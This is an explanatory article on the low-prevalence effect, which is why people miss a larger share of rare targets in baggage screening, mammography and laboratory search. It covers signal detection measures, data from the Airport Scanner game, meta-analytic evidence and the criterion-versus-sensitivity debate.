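# The low-prevalence effect: why people miss rare targets in screening and review

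## What the low-prevalence effect is and how misses are measured

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A target is whatever a person is searching for, and its prevalence is the share of trials or cases that contain one. Prevalence is very low in many important searches. Few air passengers carry a weapon, and three or four in every thousand women screened by mammography in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). Screeners and radiologists search in order to find these rare cases, so missing a larger share of them is a serious problem.

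The worry that people miss rare targets first arose in radiology, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner brought it to the psychology of visual search in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked volunteers with no training in screening whether each display of objects, somewhat like an X-ray image of a packed bag, contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff set out to explain these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

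As one empty display followed another, people answered "absent" faster, until they were giving up in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool that was there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that this haste caused the misses. Researchers have debated that explanation ever since, but the rise in misses is easy to reproduce, and not only with pictures of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites similar results from a simple laboratory task, searching for a letter T among letter Ls.

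Psychologists came to the low-prevalence effect late partly because rare targets take so many trials to study. Most laboratory searches had put a target in half or all of the displays. At 2% prevalence, a volunteer must search 1,000 displays to encounter 20 targets. A radiologist may read thousands of cases in a year, as Wolfe points out, but not in an afternoon, so much of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers.

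### Four outcomes and two rates

A search trial can end in four ways, depending on what the display contains and what the searcher answers.

| | Searcher answers "present" | Searcher answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | Hit | Miss |
| **Target absent** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of trials with a target (the top row), and the hit rate is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of trials without a target (the bottom row). Because each rate is calculated from a single row, showing more empty displays does not by itself change any of them. So if the miss rate rises when targets become rare, people are responding to the targets differently.

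The effect concerns the share of targets missed, not their number. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which Wolfe's group showed volunteers the same 20 guns and knives among 40 bags and among 1,000 bags. People missed about 20% of the weapons among 40 bags and about 40% among 1,000, or roughly four weapons and eight. Only the number of harmless bags differed.

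As prevalence falls, the number of misses in a fixed number of displays can fall even though the miss rate rises. At the miss rates from 2005, searchers viewing 1,000 displays would miss 35 of 500 tools (7%) at 50% prevalence and three of 10 (30%) at 1% prevalence. Someone who counted only missed tools would wrongly conclude that the searchers had improved.

Overall accuracy hides misses when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, a person who answers "absent" every time without looking is right on 99% of trials but misses every target.

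### Signal detection theory

A miss rate alone cannot show whether a person has become worse at seeing targets or just less willing to say "present". A screener who calls every bag dangerous misses nothing but raises a false alarm on every harmless bag. Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure the ability to detect targets separately from the willingness to say "present". *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) gives an introduction to the theory for airport screening.

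The theory assumes that a single number can represent how much evidence of a target the searcher gets from looking at a display. This number is noisy, so an empty display sometimes looks suspicious (an umbrella handle at an odd angle, say) and a display with a target sometimes does not. Over many trials, the evidence from empty displays forms one bell-shaped distribution, and the evidence from displays with targets forms another with a higher average. Because the two overlap, no rule can sort the displays perfectly. The searcher therefore sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "present" only when the evidence exceeds it.

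Two quantities then describe the searcher. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation. It measures how well the person tells targets from non-targets, wherever the cut-off lies. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. When c = 0, the person's miss rate equals their false-alarm rate. A positive c is called "conservative", meaning that the person demands more evidence and answers "absent" more often, while a negative c is called "liberal".

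Both can be worked out from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from the picture. Let the empty displays have a mean of 0 and the displays with targets a mean of d′, with a standard deviation of 1 for both distributions and the cut-off at k. The false alarm rate is the proportion of the empty-display distribution above k, so z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the proportion of the target distribution above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them gives d′ − 2k, and multiplying that sum by −1/2 gives k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two means.

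Psychologists usually use "sensitivity" to mean d′, but Wolfe warns that in medicine it means the hit rate, and "specificity" means the rate of correct rejections. A radiologist who becomes more conservative loses sensitivity in the medical sense even if d′ hasn't changed. Here, "sensitivity" always means d′.

### A worked example

Fleck and Mitroff published the rates needed for the calculation. Ten of their volunteers searched for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds and food, and could not change an answer once they had given it. Each saw 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The counts below are totals for all ten people, calculated from the average rates and the numbers of trials.

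| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays with a tool | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Misses | 100 (10%) | 38 (19%) | 62 (31%) |
| Displays without a tool | 1,000 | 1,800 | 9,800 |
| False alarms | 7 (0.70%) | 4 (0.22%) | 6 (0.06%) |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 0.878 | 0.496 |
| z(F) | −2.457 | −2.848 | −3.239 |
| d′ | 3.74 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| c | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.37 |

At 50% prevalence the hit rate is 0.90 and the false alarm rate is 0.0070, so d′ is 1.282 + 2.457, or about 3.74, and c is half of 2.457 − 1.282, or about 0.59. At 2% prevalence the hit rate falls to 0.69 and the false alarm rate to 0.0006. The lower hit rate reduces d′ almost exactly as much as the lower false alarm rate raises it, so d′ is still about 3.73, but both changes raise c, which is now about 1.37. On this reading, the volunteers could tell a tool from a toy as well as before, but they had raised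 their cut-off by nearly 0.8 standard deviations, which tripled the miss rate. Their overall accuracy still rose from about 95% to about 99%, because nearly all the displays were now empty and they were nearly always right about empty displays.

This result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and the 0.06% figure represents only about six keypresses in 9,800 displays. With three false alarms, d′ at 2% prevalence would be about 3.92, and with nine it would be about 3.61. The near-perfect agreement across the table is therefore partly luck. Many experiments are needed to settle whether sensitivity holds steady, so this example is better taken as an illustration of the arithmetic.

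Calculating d′ from group averages can give a different result from averaging each person's d′, because the z of an average is not the average of the z's. The airport screeners Sterchi and colleagues tested had an average hit rate of 79% on familiar weapons and an average false alarm rate of 9%. These averages give a d′ of about 2.15, but the average of the screeners' own d′ values was 2.25.

It is better to calculate d′ separately for each person, but this is difficult with so few false alarms. With six false alarms among ten people, at least four people have none, and a false-alarm rate of zero gives an infinite d′. One common correction adds half a false alarm to the count and one trial to the total, and does the same for hits. For a volunteer with no false alarms, the corrected rate is then 0.5 in 101 at 50% prevalence and 0.5 in 981 at 2%. If the hit rate stayed the same, d′ would appear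 to be about 0.7 higher at 2% prevalence, only because that block contained more empty displays.

There is also an assumption inside d′ that may fail, namely that the two distributions are equally wide. Prohibited items differ in how hard they are to see, and that variety could spread out the evidence from bags that contain one. For such cases there is a more general measure, d_a:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

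Here s is the standard deviation for displays without targets divided by that for displays with targets. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. In several experiments with X-ray images of baggage, estimates of s were about 0.5 to 0.6.

Sterchi and colleagues tested this implication by asking 31 professional screeners to judge some images as they would at work, and to pass others only if they could recognise every object as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners whose answers hardly changed. Among the remaining 21, hits on familiar weapons rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%. A sound measure of ability should stay the same when people change only how readily they call an image suspicious. But d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, while d_a, with s set at 0.6, went from 2.03 to 2.08, a difference that chance could easily explain. The screeners looked at the weapons about equally often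 under both instructions, so the stricter rule seems to have changed their decisions rather than their scanning.

For tasks of this kind, a shift towards "absent" raises d′ by itself, so a level d′ could conceal some loss of ability. In the tool search, d′ did not fall at low prevalence, but if s were 0.6 there too, the same hit and false alarm rates would give a d_a of 3.34 at 50% prevalence and 2.96 at 2%. Nobody has established that value of s for photographs of toys and tools on a white background, and Sterchi and colleagues warn against applying it to every search task. Still, a conclusion that sensitivity did not change depends on the model behind the measure as well as on people's performance, so it matters which measure an experiment used.

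### Where a rare target can be lost

Even a sound estimate of c describes only the pattern of people's answers, not what produced it. In an example from Scientific American, a friend suggests looking for lions. In a city park, most people would look around briefly and wouldn't shout at a patch of light brown at the edge of their vision. On safari, they might search all day and shout at the same patch. People in the park search for less time and want more evidence before they shout. Either difference can make a miss more likely and raise c, and so can pressing the wrong key.

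A searcher can miss a rare target in several ways. In a selection error, attention never reaches the target and the eyes do not land on it. One reason may be mind wandering, which is central to the account Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Another is stopping too soon. The quitting threshold is the point at which someone who has found nothing gives up and answers "absent". A low threshold leaves parts of the display unexamined, so early stopping appears in eye-tracking records as extra selection errors. In an identification error, the eyes land on the target but the searcher fails to identify it. Radiology researchers divide these errors further by how long the eyes rest on the target. In a scheme Wolfe describes, a look of less than about half a second counts as a failure to recognise the target, and a longer look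 counts as a wrong decision about it. In an execution error, the searcher notices the target but answers "absent" out of habit after hundreds of empty displays. Fleck and Mitroff attributed most of the extra misses in their experiment to execution errors.

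## How the miss rate grows as targets become extremely rare

Psychologists seldom study prevalence below 1% because it takes too many displays. Several laboratories have treated 20 targets as the minimum for a usable miss rate, so the number of displays required is 20 divided by the prevalence. That is already 1,000 displays at 2% prevalence. At 0.1% it is 20,000, which would take nearly 17 hours even at a brisk three seconds per display.

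| Prevalence | Displays for 20 targets | Time at three seconds per display |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | about 17 hours |
| 0.05% | 40,000 | about 33 hours |

Twenty targets still give only a rough estimate of a volunteer's miss rate. Someone whose true miss rate is 30% will miss six of the 20 on average, but missing anywhere from two to ten would not be unusual. Researchers could share the displays among many people, but at 0.05% prevalence, about nine in ten volunteers who searched 200 displays each would see no target, so they could not learn from experience whether targets were rare or extremely rare.

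Some targets that matter in practice are extremely rare. For example, architectural distortions, a sign of possible breast cancer, appear in fewer than 0.05% of mammography cases (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014, *The ultra-rare-item effect*). Stephen Mitroff had already studied rare targets in the laboratory with Fleck. To study targets that appear in well under 1% of searches, he and Adam Biggs, both then at Duke University, used records from a phone game.

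### The Airport Scanner game

In Kedlin's game Airport Scanner, the player acts as an airport security officer. Bags move along a conveyor belt as simulated X-ray images, full of overlapping see-through objects. Prohibited items include guns, sticks of dynamite, scissors and oversized bottles. Players tap any prohibited item they spot. They can swipe a bag that looks harmless along the belt to earn bonus points, so the game rewards speed as well as accuracy. Players get visual feedback after each bag, according to *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information* (Callahan-Flintoft, Cox and colleagues, 2026), which used the game to study how earlier bags affect later searches.

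Kedlin records play anonymously, under terms players accept when they install the game, and shares the records with researchers. By the end of 2013, Mitroff's group had access to over 1.5 billion trials, more than any laboratory could collect. Cox, Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues, in *A high fidelity quantification of the time course of learning consolidation*, later put the total at about 3.8 billion trials from 15.7 million users. Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues (2015), in *What can 1 billion trials tell us about visual search?*, argue that researchers can use such data to answer questions that are intractable in a laboratory, and how often people miss extremely rare targets is an obvious candidate.

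### Hit rates for common and ultra-rare items

Mitroff and Biggs analysed play from December 2012 to March 2013, covering 78 types of prohibited item. Duke's press release, published as Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), gives the number of bags as more than 20 million. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million, which is probably an error. Either number is large enough, because even if only two million bags had qualified for the analysis, an item in 0.1% of them would have appeared about 2,000 times, and its hit rate could be estimated to within about two percentage points.

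Thirty of the 78 item types were "ultra-rare", each appearing in less than 0.15% of bags. Players missed these items 73% of the time, compared with 8% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags.

Between these groups, detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency:

H = a + b · log₁₀(f)

Here H is the hit rate for one type of item, f is the percentage of bags that contain it, and a and b are constants. Mitroff and Biggs report an adjusted R² of .92, so the logarithm of frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in hit rate.

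Because the miss rate varies with the logarithm of an item's frequency, halving that frequency raises the miss rate by the same number of percentage points whether the item goes from 2% of bags to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the relation were linear, the first change would raise it ten times as much as the second.

We can sketch the curve from the two average hit rates by assuming a typical frequency for each group. Items in the game appeared in anywhere from a little under 0.1% to about 4% of bags, so we use 0.1% for the ultra-rare items and 2% for the common ones. The hit rate rises by 65 points over this twentyfold difference in frequency. Since log₁₀(20) is about 1.30, b is 65 / 1.30, or about 50, and a is about 77.

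| Share of bags with the item | Hit rate on the sketched curve | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.2% | 42% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

These constants are illustrative, and a different typical frequency would make the curve steeper or shallower. But any logarithmic curve is steepest where items are rarest. On this curve, the hit rate falls by about one percentage point when an item drops from 2% of bags to 1.9%, and by 15 points when it drops from 0.2% to 0.1%.

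The sketched curve would give a hit rate of 107% for an item in 4% of bags and zero for an item in about 0.03% of them, so the real relation must flatten at both ends. Architectural distortions, at under 0.05% of cases, are rarer than nearly any item in the game, so it would be unwise to use the bottom of the curve to estimate a radiologist's hit rate for them.

The laboratory results have a similar shape but a much gentler slope. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, two successive fivefold cuts in prevalence raised the miss rate by 9 and then 12 percentage points, which roughly fits a logarithmic relation. The increase is about 15 points for each tenfold cut, compared with about 50 in the sketch for Airport Scanner. However, three prevalence levels are a weak basis for a curve, and the two tasks were very different, including in the kind of rarity they varied.

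### Rare targets and rare types of target

Fleck and Mitroff changed how often any tool appeared, so at low prevalence most of the displays their volunteers searched contained no tool. In Airport Scanner, about half of the bags contained something prohibited, and only the individual types were rare. If each of those bags had held a single item and all 78 types had been equally common, each type would have appeared in about 0.64% of bags. A player could therefore find something in about every second bag and still search a thousand bags without seeing one particular kind of bomb.

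This makes the 73% miss rate harder to blame on general inattention, as Mitroff pointed out in the Duke release. It also fits poorly with Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's explanation that long runs of empty displays make people hasty. Mitroff suggested that players had become sensitive to how often each item appeared and gave the rare ones low priority. The hit rates are consistent with that, although they do not show where players looked or what they were thinking.

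The 27% figure therefore doesn't predict how someone would perform when searching for a single kind of target at 0.1% prevalence. Having one target to remember instead of 78 should make the search easier, but that person will typically see about a thousand empty displays for every target, which should make it harder. Mammography combines both kinds of rarity, since few women screened have cancer and any particular sign of cancer is rarer still. Airport checkpoints may be closer to the game, because screeners regularly find pocket knives and badly packed medicines but hardly ever find a gun.

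Laboratory experiments can separate the two quantities on a smaller scale. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes experiments by Godwin and colleagues in which volunteers searched for either of two T shapes among L shapes. Half of the trials contained a target, but one T appeared on 45% of trials and the other on only 5%. 400 trials therefore yield 20 rare targets, and the volunteer never faces a long run of empty displays. A frequency of 5% is far from ultra-rare, but the experimenters control what the targets look like and how often each one appears, whereas Mitroff and Biggs controlled neither.

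### Other explanations for the misses

Kedlin chose the size, colour and frequency of every item to make a good game. If it happened to make the rare items small or faint, players would miss them more often even if rarity itself had no effect. Mitroff said in 2013 that his group had replicated the effect several times. Replication within the same game makes a chance result unlikely, but it does little to answer this objection, because the items remain the same.

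Frequency alone could not explain why players found some ultra-rare items quite often, so *Rare, but obviously there* (Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff, 2014) also examined salience, the degree to which an item stands out from its surroundings. Both frequency and salience predicted how often players found an item, but frequency was the better predictor. Among the ultra-rare items, players were more likely to miss the less salient ones.

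The follow-up still compared different items, and salience may not capture everything that makes an item hard to recognise. A cleaner test keeps the targets the same and changes which of them is rare. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, 27 people looked for targets defined by colour and targets defined by orientation. Colour targets were more frequent in one condition and orientation targets in the other. People missed more of each type when it was the rarer one. They also missed more orientation targets in general, probably because these stood out less. The overall miss rate was about the same in both conditions. This is good evidence that relative rarity itself causes misses, but it doesn't show that the effect is as large as the gap between 8% and 73%.

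Familiarity is harder to rule out as an explanation in the game. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed only "elite" players, who had already seen all 78 items, according to iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening*. But these players did not necessarily know every item well. Reaching the elite level takes at least 618 bags. In that many bags, an item with a frequency of 2% would appear about 12 times, and an item with a frequency of 0.1% would probably not appear at all if the game introduced items at random. Kedlin brings in new items gradually, so the real counts will differ, but players still get less practice with rare items.

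The salience study does not remove this difference in the amount of practice. The colour and orientation experiment is more helpful because people can recognise a colour without seeing hundreds of examples. Unfamiliarity could account for some of the misses in the game. Showing people more pictures of a rare weapon might make it familiar, but would not necessarily change how often they expect to find it in a real bag.

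Medical Xpress (2014) reports that the researchers cannot control who plays the game, and Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues note that several people may share one device or play somewhere noisy. For that reason, they discarded response times below a quarter of a second or above ten seconds, which removed about 4% of players. Distracted or unskilled players would lower the hit rates for all items, but they would not readily produce a 65-point gap between common and ultra-rare items, because the same pool of players searched for both.

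The lack of real stakes is a more serious limitation. Players found 92% of the common items, so they seem to have been trying. But someone playing for points has little reason to look hard for an object that appears once in a thousand bags, whereas a screener has a strong reason to look for a bomb, however rare bombs are. The salience study cannot show whether real stakes would make a difference, because its players had none either. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Mitroff and Biggs had not tested professional screeners but planned to. The 27% hit rate is best treated as a result for experienced players of a fast game, and the general pattern as something to look for in professionals.

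The data also don't record what players thought each tapped object was. A player who taps a harmless object might have mistaken it for a pistol, a knife or a stick of dynamite. Each type of item therefore has a hit rate but no false alarm rate of its own, so the data cannot show whether players demanded more evidence before tapping a rare item or were worse at telling it from the harmless objects around it.

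## A bias towards answering "absent", or a loss of ability to tell targets apart

People could miss a larger share of rare targets because they have become less willing to answer "present" (a stricter criterion) or less able to tell targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity). Both changes increase misses, but only a stricter criterion also reduces false alarms.

Suppose a searcher misses 10% of targets and has a 10% false alarm rate at 50% prevalence, then misses 31% of targets when they become rare. The formulas for d′ and c then give the false alarm rate each explanation predicts.

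| | 50% prevalence | Rare targets: stricter criterion, same sensitivity | Rare targets: lower sensitivity, same cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.78 |
| c | 0 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

c rises in both cases, even though the cut-off in the last column has not moved. This is because the midpoint from which c is measured shifts when the two distributions move closer together. A higher c is therefore weak evidence of a stricter criterion unless false alarms have also fallen.

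The distinction matters for reducing misses. Searchers who have only become stricter can return to their old miss rate by flagging more displays, though the false alarms they had been avoiding will also return. If they have lost sensitivity, getting back to that miss rate would produce more false alarms than they made before.

False alarms fall when targets become rare. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, asked 100 students to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and analysed the answers of 97. The figures below come from the session in which the students were not filmed.

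| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.3% | 19.0% | 33.4% |
| False alarm rate | 2.73% | 0.37% | 0.13% |
| d′ | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.45 |
| c | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1.24 |

The students' criterion (c) rose by more than one standard deviation between 50% and 2% prevalence, while their sensitivity (d′) fell by only 0.18. The experiment therefore strongly supports a change of criterion, but it does not quite rule out some loss of sensitivity, because the small fall in d′ was statistically significant when the filmed and unfilmed sessions were combined.

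In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) made prevalence rise and fall in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The volunteers' criterion changed with prevalence, but their d′ did not. When 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target, people raised more false alarms. A shifting criterion predicts both these false alarms and the misses at low prevalence.

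### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The largest on this question is by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They collected 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of people performing the same kind of search at low prevalence (1–30%) and at medium prevalence (40–60%). For each comparison they calculated Hedges' g, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, with a correction for small samples. They subtracted the low-prevalence score from the medium-prevalence score, so a negative g for the criterion means people were stricter when targets were rare.

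| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The criterion effect is very large. If people's criteria follow a normal curve, a g of −1.80 means the average person searching for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people searching at medium prevalence. The sensitivity effect is small and not statistically significant.

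The prediction interval shows where the result of a new study is likely to fall, whereas the confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average. For the criterion, even the prediction interval is below zero, so a new experiment should find a shift in the same direction. For sensitivity, the prediction interval extends well to either side of zero. If the true effects are normally distributed with the spread that Caruso and colleagues estimated, d′ falls by at least half a standard deviation in about one comparison in six and rises by at least that much in about one in twenty. Prevalence may therefore affect d′ in some tasks even though it has little effect on average.

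Caruso and colleagues attribute such differences to the characteristics of the tasks rather than to prevalence alone. But each comparison uses much the same task at two prevalences, so a task's characteristics can only matter by changing the effect of prevalence or how well d′ measures that effect.

The criterion shifted more in experiments with a wider gap in prevalence, by 0.054 in g for each percentage point. The gaps ran from 25 to 48 points, which amounts to a difference of about 1.2 in g between the narrowest and the widest. The relation looked roughly linear, unlike the logarithmic one in Airport Scanner, but most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%. That range is too narrow to show the shape of the curve, and it provides little evidence about prevalence below 1%.

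Trial-level feedback, which tells people after every trial whether they were right, was also associated with a larger shift (b = −0.97, 95% CI −1.86 to −0.08). The estimated difference is almost one standard deviation, but the interval runs from nearly zero to about twice that. One likely reason is that feedback shows people how rare targets are. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication. Many working screeners seldom learn whether they were right, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in such jobs.

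These results deserve less confidence than the average shift. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions, and about one would be expected to reach the usual 5% significance threshold by chance alone. Only two reached it, with p-values of .034 and .015, and neither would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. It counts in the results' favour that the researchers had predicted both. The feedback result also comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in ways other than feedback.

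The size of the shift did not reliably depend on whether the searchers were professionals or novices, on time limits, or on whether they searched medical images, baggage, everyday objects or letters. Searches among simple shapes had too few usable results to be tested.

Todd Horowitz, who worked with Wolfe on the 2005 experiments, published an earlier meta-analysis in 2017, with 37 effects from 13 publications. According to Caruso and colleagues, he also found that prevalence changes the criterion rather than sensitivity, but with smaller shifts in searches of simulated baggage and larger ones in searches among shapes. The newer analysis disagrees with him on baggage and could not test shapes. Only seven publications appear in both analyses, and Horowitz did not describe adjusting for the several effects that came from the same publication. Such effects tend to be similar, so treating them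 as independent can make a chance difference look reliable. Horowitz did not test feedback.

For the newer analysis, Caruso and colleagues identified roughly 140 eligible effects but could use fewer than half, because the other publications did not report enough data. The smaller, less precise studies also tended to find larger criterion shifts. This can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier cause. Larger effects would also look less precise even if every result were published, because the standard error of Hedges' g grows with g. The direction of the shift seems reliable, but the estimate of −1.80 could well overstate its size.

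### Why a level d′ can hide a loss

The conclusion that sensitivity holds steady depends on d′, which is a poor measure here for several reasons. The most obvious is that people searching for rare targets make very few false alarms. In Miyazaki's 10% condition, each student saw about 90 empty displays, and there was on average one false alarm for every three students, so at least two-thirds of the students made none. Their d′ therefore depends on how researchers correct a rate of zero. When Caruso and colleagues had raw data, they replaced zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials, and adjusted perfect hit rates similarly.

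Under that rule, a student who made no errors in Miyazaki's experiment would get a d′ of about 4.65 at 50% prevalence, 4.18 at 10% and 4.73 at 2%. These maximums differ only because the conditions contained different numbers of displays. The maximum is lowest at 10% prevalence, where Miyazaki also found the lowest d′. If he used a similar correction, part of that dip may be due to the correction rather than the students' ability.

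Unequal variances are a more serious problem, because they bias d′ in a consistent direction. Rewriting d_a, the measure that allows for them, in terms of d′ and c shows how the bias arises:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [(1 + s)/2 · d′ − (1 − s) · c]

With s at 0.6, a typical value for baggage, d_a is about 0.97 d′ − 0.49 c, so if c rises by one while d′ stays the same, d_a falls by about half a unit. For Miyazaki's students, d_a would fall by 0.68, from 3.43 at 50% prevalence to 2.75 at 2%, while d′ falls by only 0.18.

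Variances do seem to be unequal in many detection tasks. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reports a reanalysis of 11 datasets in which people judged whether a visual stimulus was present. The researchers estimated the two spreads from people's confidence and, separately, from their response times. The evidence was about one and a half times as variable when the stimulus was present (s ≈ 0.7). On average, d′ was 29% higher than d_a by the confidence method and 36% higher by the response-time method, and it overstated ability most for people with strict criteria. Low prevalence makes people's criteria stricter, so the overstatement should be largest when targets are rare. However, the datasets did not come from searches for rare targets, where s may be different.

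This can be checked for baggage screening. If a person's ability stays the same while the criterion moves, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with slope s. Sterchi and colleagues estimated this slope without changing prevalence. They asked 124 professional screeners how confident they were in each answer and treated each level of confidence as a different criterion. The average slope was 0.54 for the 122 screeners with usable data. They also list several baggage experiments that did change prevalence, including those Wolfe's group published in 2007, and in these the slope was about 0.6.

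The slope across prevalence levels is close to the slope from confidence ratings. If people had lost much ability at low prevalence, their hit rates would have dropped further and the slope across prevalence levels would have been clearly steeper. This is better evidence for a pure criterion shift than a constant d′ would be, although the people and images differed between experiments. The searches for tools are harder to interpret because there are no confidence ratings for those displays. The slope across prevalence is about 1.0 in Fleck and Mitroff's data and 1.2 in Miyazaki's, which could mean either that s was also that high or that people had lost some ability.

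People searching a display judge one object after another and at some point stop, but even d_a treats the display as a single piece of evidence. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore rejected models with one overall criterion in favour of two settings, a criterion for judging each object and a quitting threshold. An example shows how this affects d′. Each display has 20 objects, and the searcher recognises 95% of the targets they examine and mistakes one harmless object in a thousand for a target.

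| | Examines all 20 objects | Examines only 14 | Examines all 20, with a stricter criterion for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 67% | 67% |
| False alarm rate | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| d′ | 3.71 | 2.64 | 4.01 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.57 |

The searcher's ability to judge an object is the same in all three columns (the last one assumes equal variances for individual objects). Yet stopping early lowers d′ for the display by more than 1, while a stricter criterion raises it. Someone who did a little of both could show no change in d′. Both changes also raise c, so a higher c could come from either one.

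### Experiments in which sensitivity did change

Several studies have found that d′ changes with prevalence, but not always in the same direction. In the baggage experiments with slopes of about 0.6, d′ was higher at low prevalence, which is what unequal variances would produce in people whose ability had not changed. Sterchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolfe's group in which newly trained airport screeners had a lower d′ at low prevalence. Unequal variances of the usual kind cannot explain that result and would hide part of the loss. Early stopping or pressing the wrong key out of habit could explain the lower d′, because both reduce hits while preventing few false alarms.

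The kind of memory used to remember the target may also matter. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, compared searches at 10% and 90% prevalence, both for objects people had memorised beforehand and for objects they had seen in a picture a moment earlier. Miss rates rose by similar amounts at low prevalence for both kinds of target, but sensitivity fell for the memorised objects and rose for the objects just seen.

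Unequal variances could explain the result with the objects just seen, but they could explain the opposite result with the memorised objects only if the variances also differed between the two searches. At 10% prevalence, sensitivity correlated with how long people took to reject an empty display, which suggests that the thoroughness of the search played a part. The difference can't yet be attributed to memory alone, because Collins and Schmidt cued the memorised objects with words and the others with pictures. The work is also a conference poster, and few other prevalence experiments have compared the two kinds of memory.

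### Educated guesses

People sometimes finish a search undecided, and they can then guess based on how common targets are. Schwark, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search*, observed this by letting volunteers report a target either by clicking on it or, if they had not seen it, by clicking a "target present" button. Volunteers used the button more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common. People answered in a similar pattern in a further experiment where no targets appeared.

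Such guesses can be quite sensible. Let p be the prevalence and q the share of the display that someone has examined without finding a target. If they would have recognised any target they looked at, the probability that the rest of the display contains one is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If a person has examined 70% of a display without finding a target, the probability that one is present is 73% at 90% prevalence, 23% at 50% prevalence and 0.6% at 2% prevalence. A person who guesses from these odds will say "present" fairly often when targets are common and almost never when they are rare. People seem to take into account both prevalence and how much of the display they have examined. When experimenters removed the display after five or ten fixations, volunteers guessed "present" more often at higher prevalence, and less often after ten fixations than after five.

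Guessing complicates the dispute over criterion and sensitivity because a drop in guessing can raise the criterion measure, c, at low prevalence without any change in how people judge what they see. At 50% prevalence, people sometimes guess "present" without having found a target, and lucky guesses turn some misses into hits. When targets become rare, people stop guessing and those misses reappear. Wolfe and Van Wert's model did not include such guesses, because it assumed that people always answer "absent" when a search ends without finding a target.

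But the false alarm rate limits how much of the effect guessing can explain. Miyazaki's students had a false alarm rate of 2.7% at 50% prevalence. Even if every false alarm was a guess, and people guessed equally often after overlooking a target, guessing would have turned only 2.7% of their would-be misses into hits. Without guessing, their miss rate would have been about 6.5% instead of 6.3%, still far below the 33% they reached at 2% prevalence. Guessing could explain more of the effect in difficult searches. With a false alarm rate of 20%, for example, it could turn up to a fifth of would-be misses into hits.

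## Stopping the search too soon

A search has no natural end until the target is found, so the searcher has to decide when to give up. Someone looking for car keys, for example, has to choose when to leave one room and try the next. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes this decision as weighing the time saved by stopping against the risk of missing the keys.

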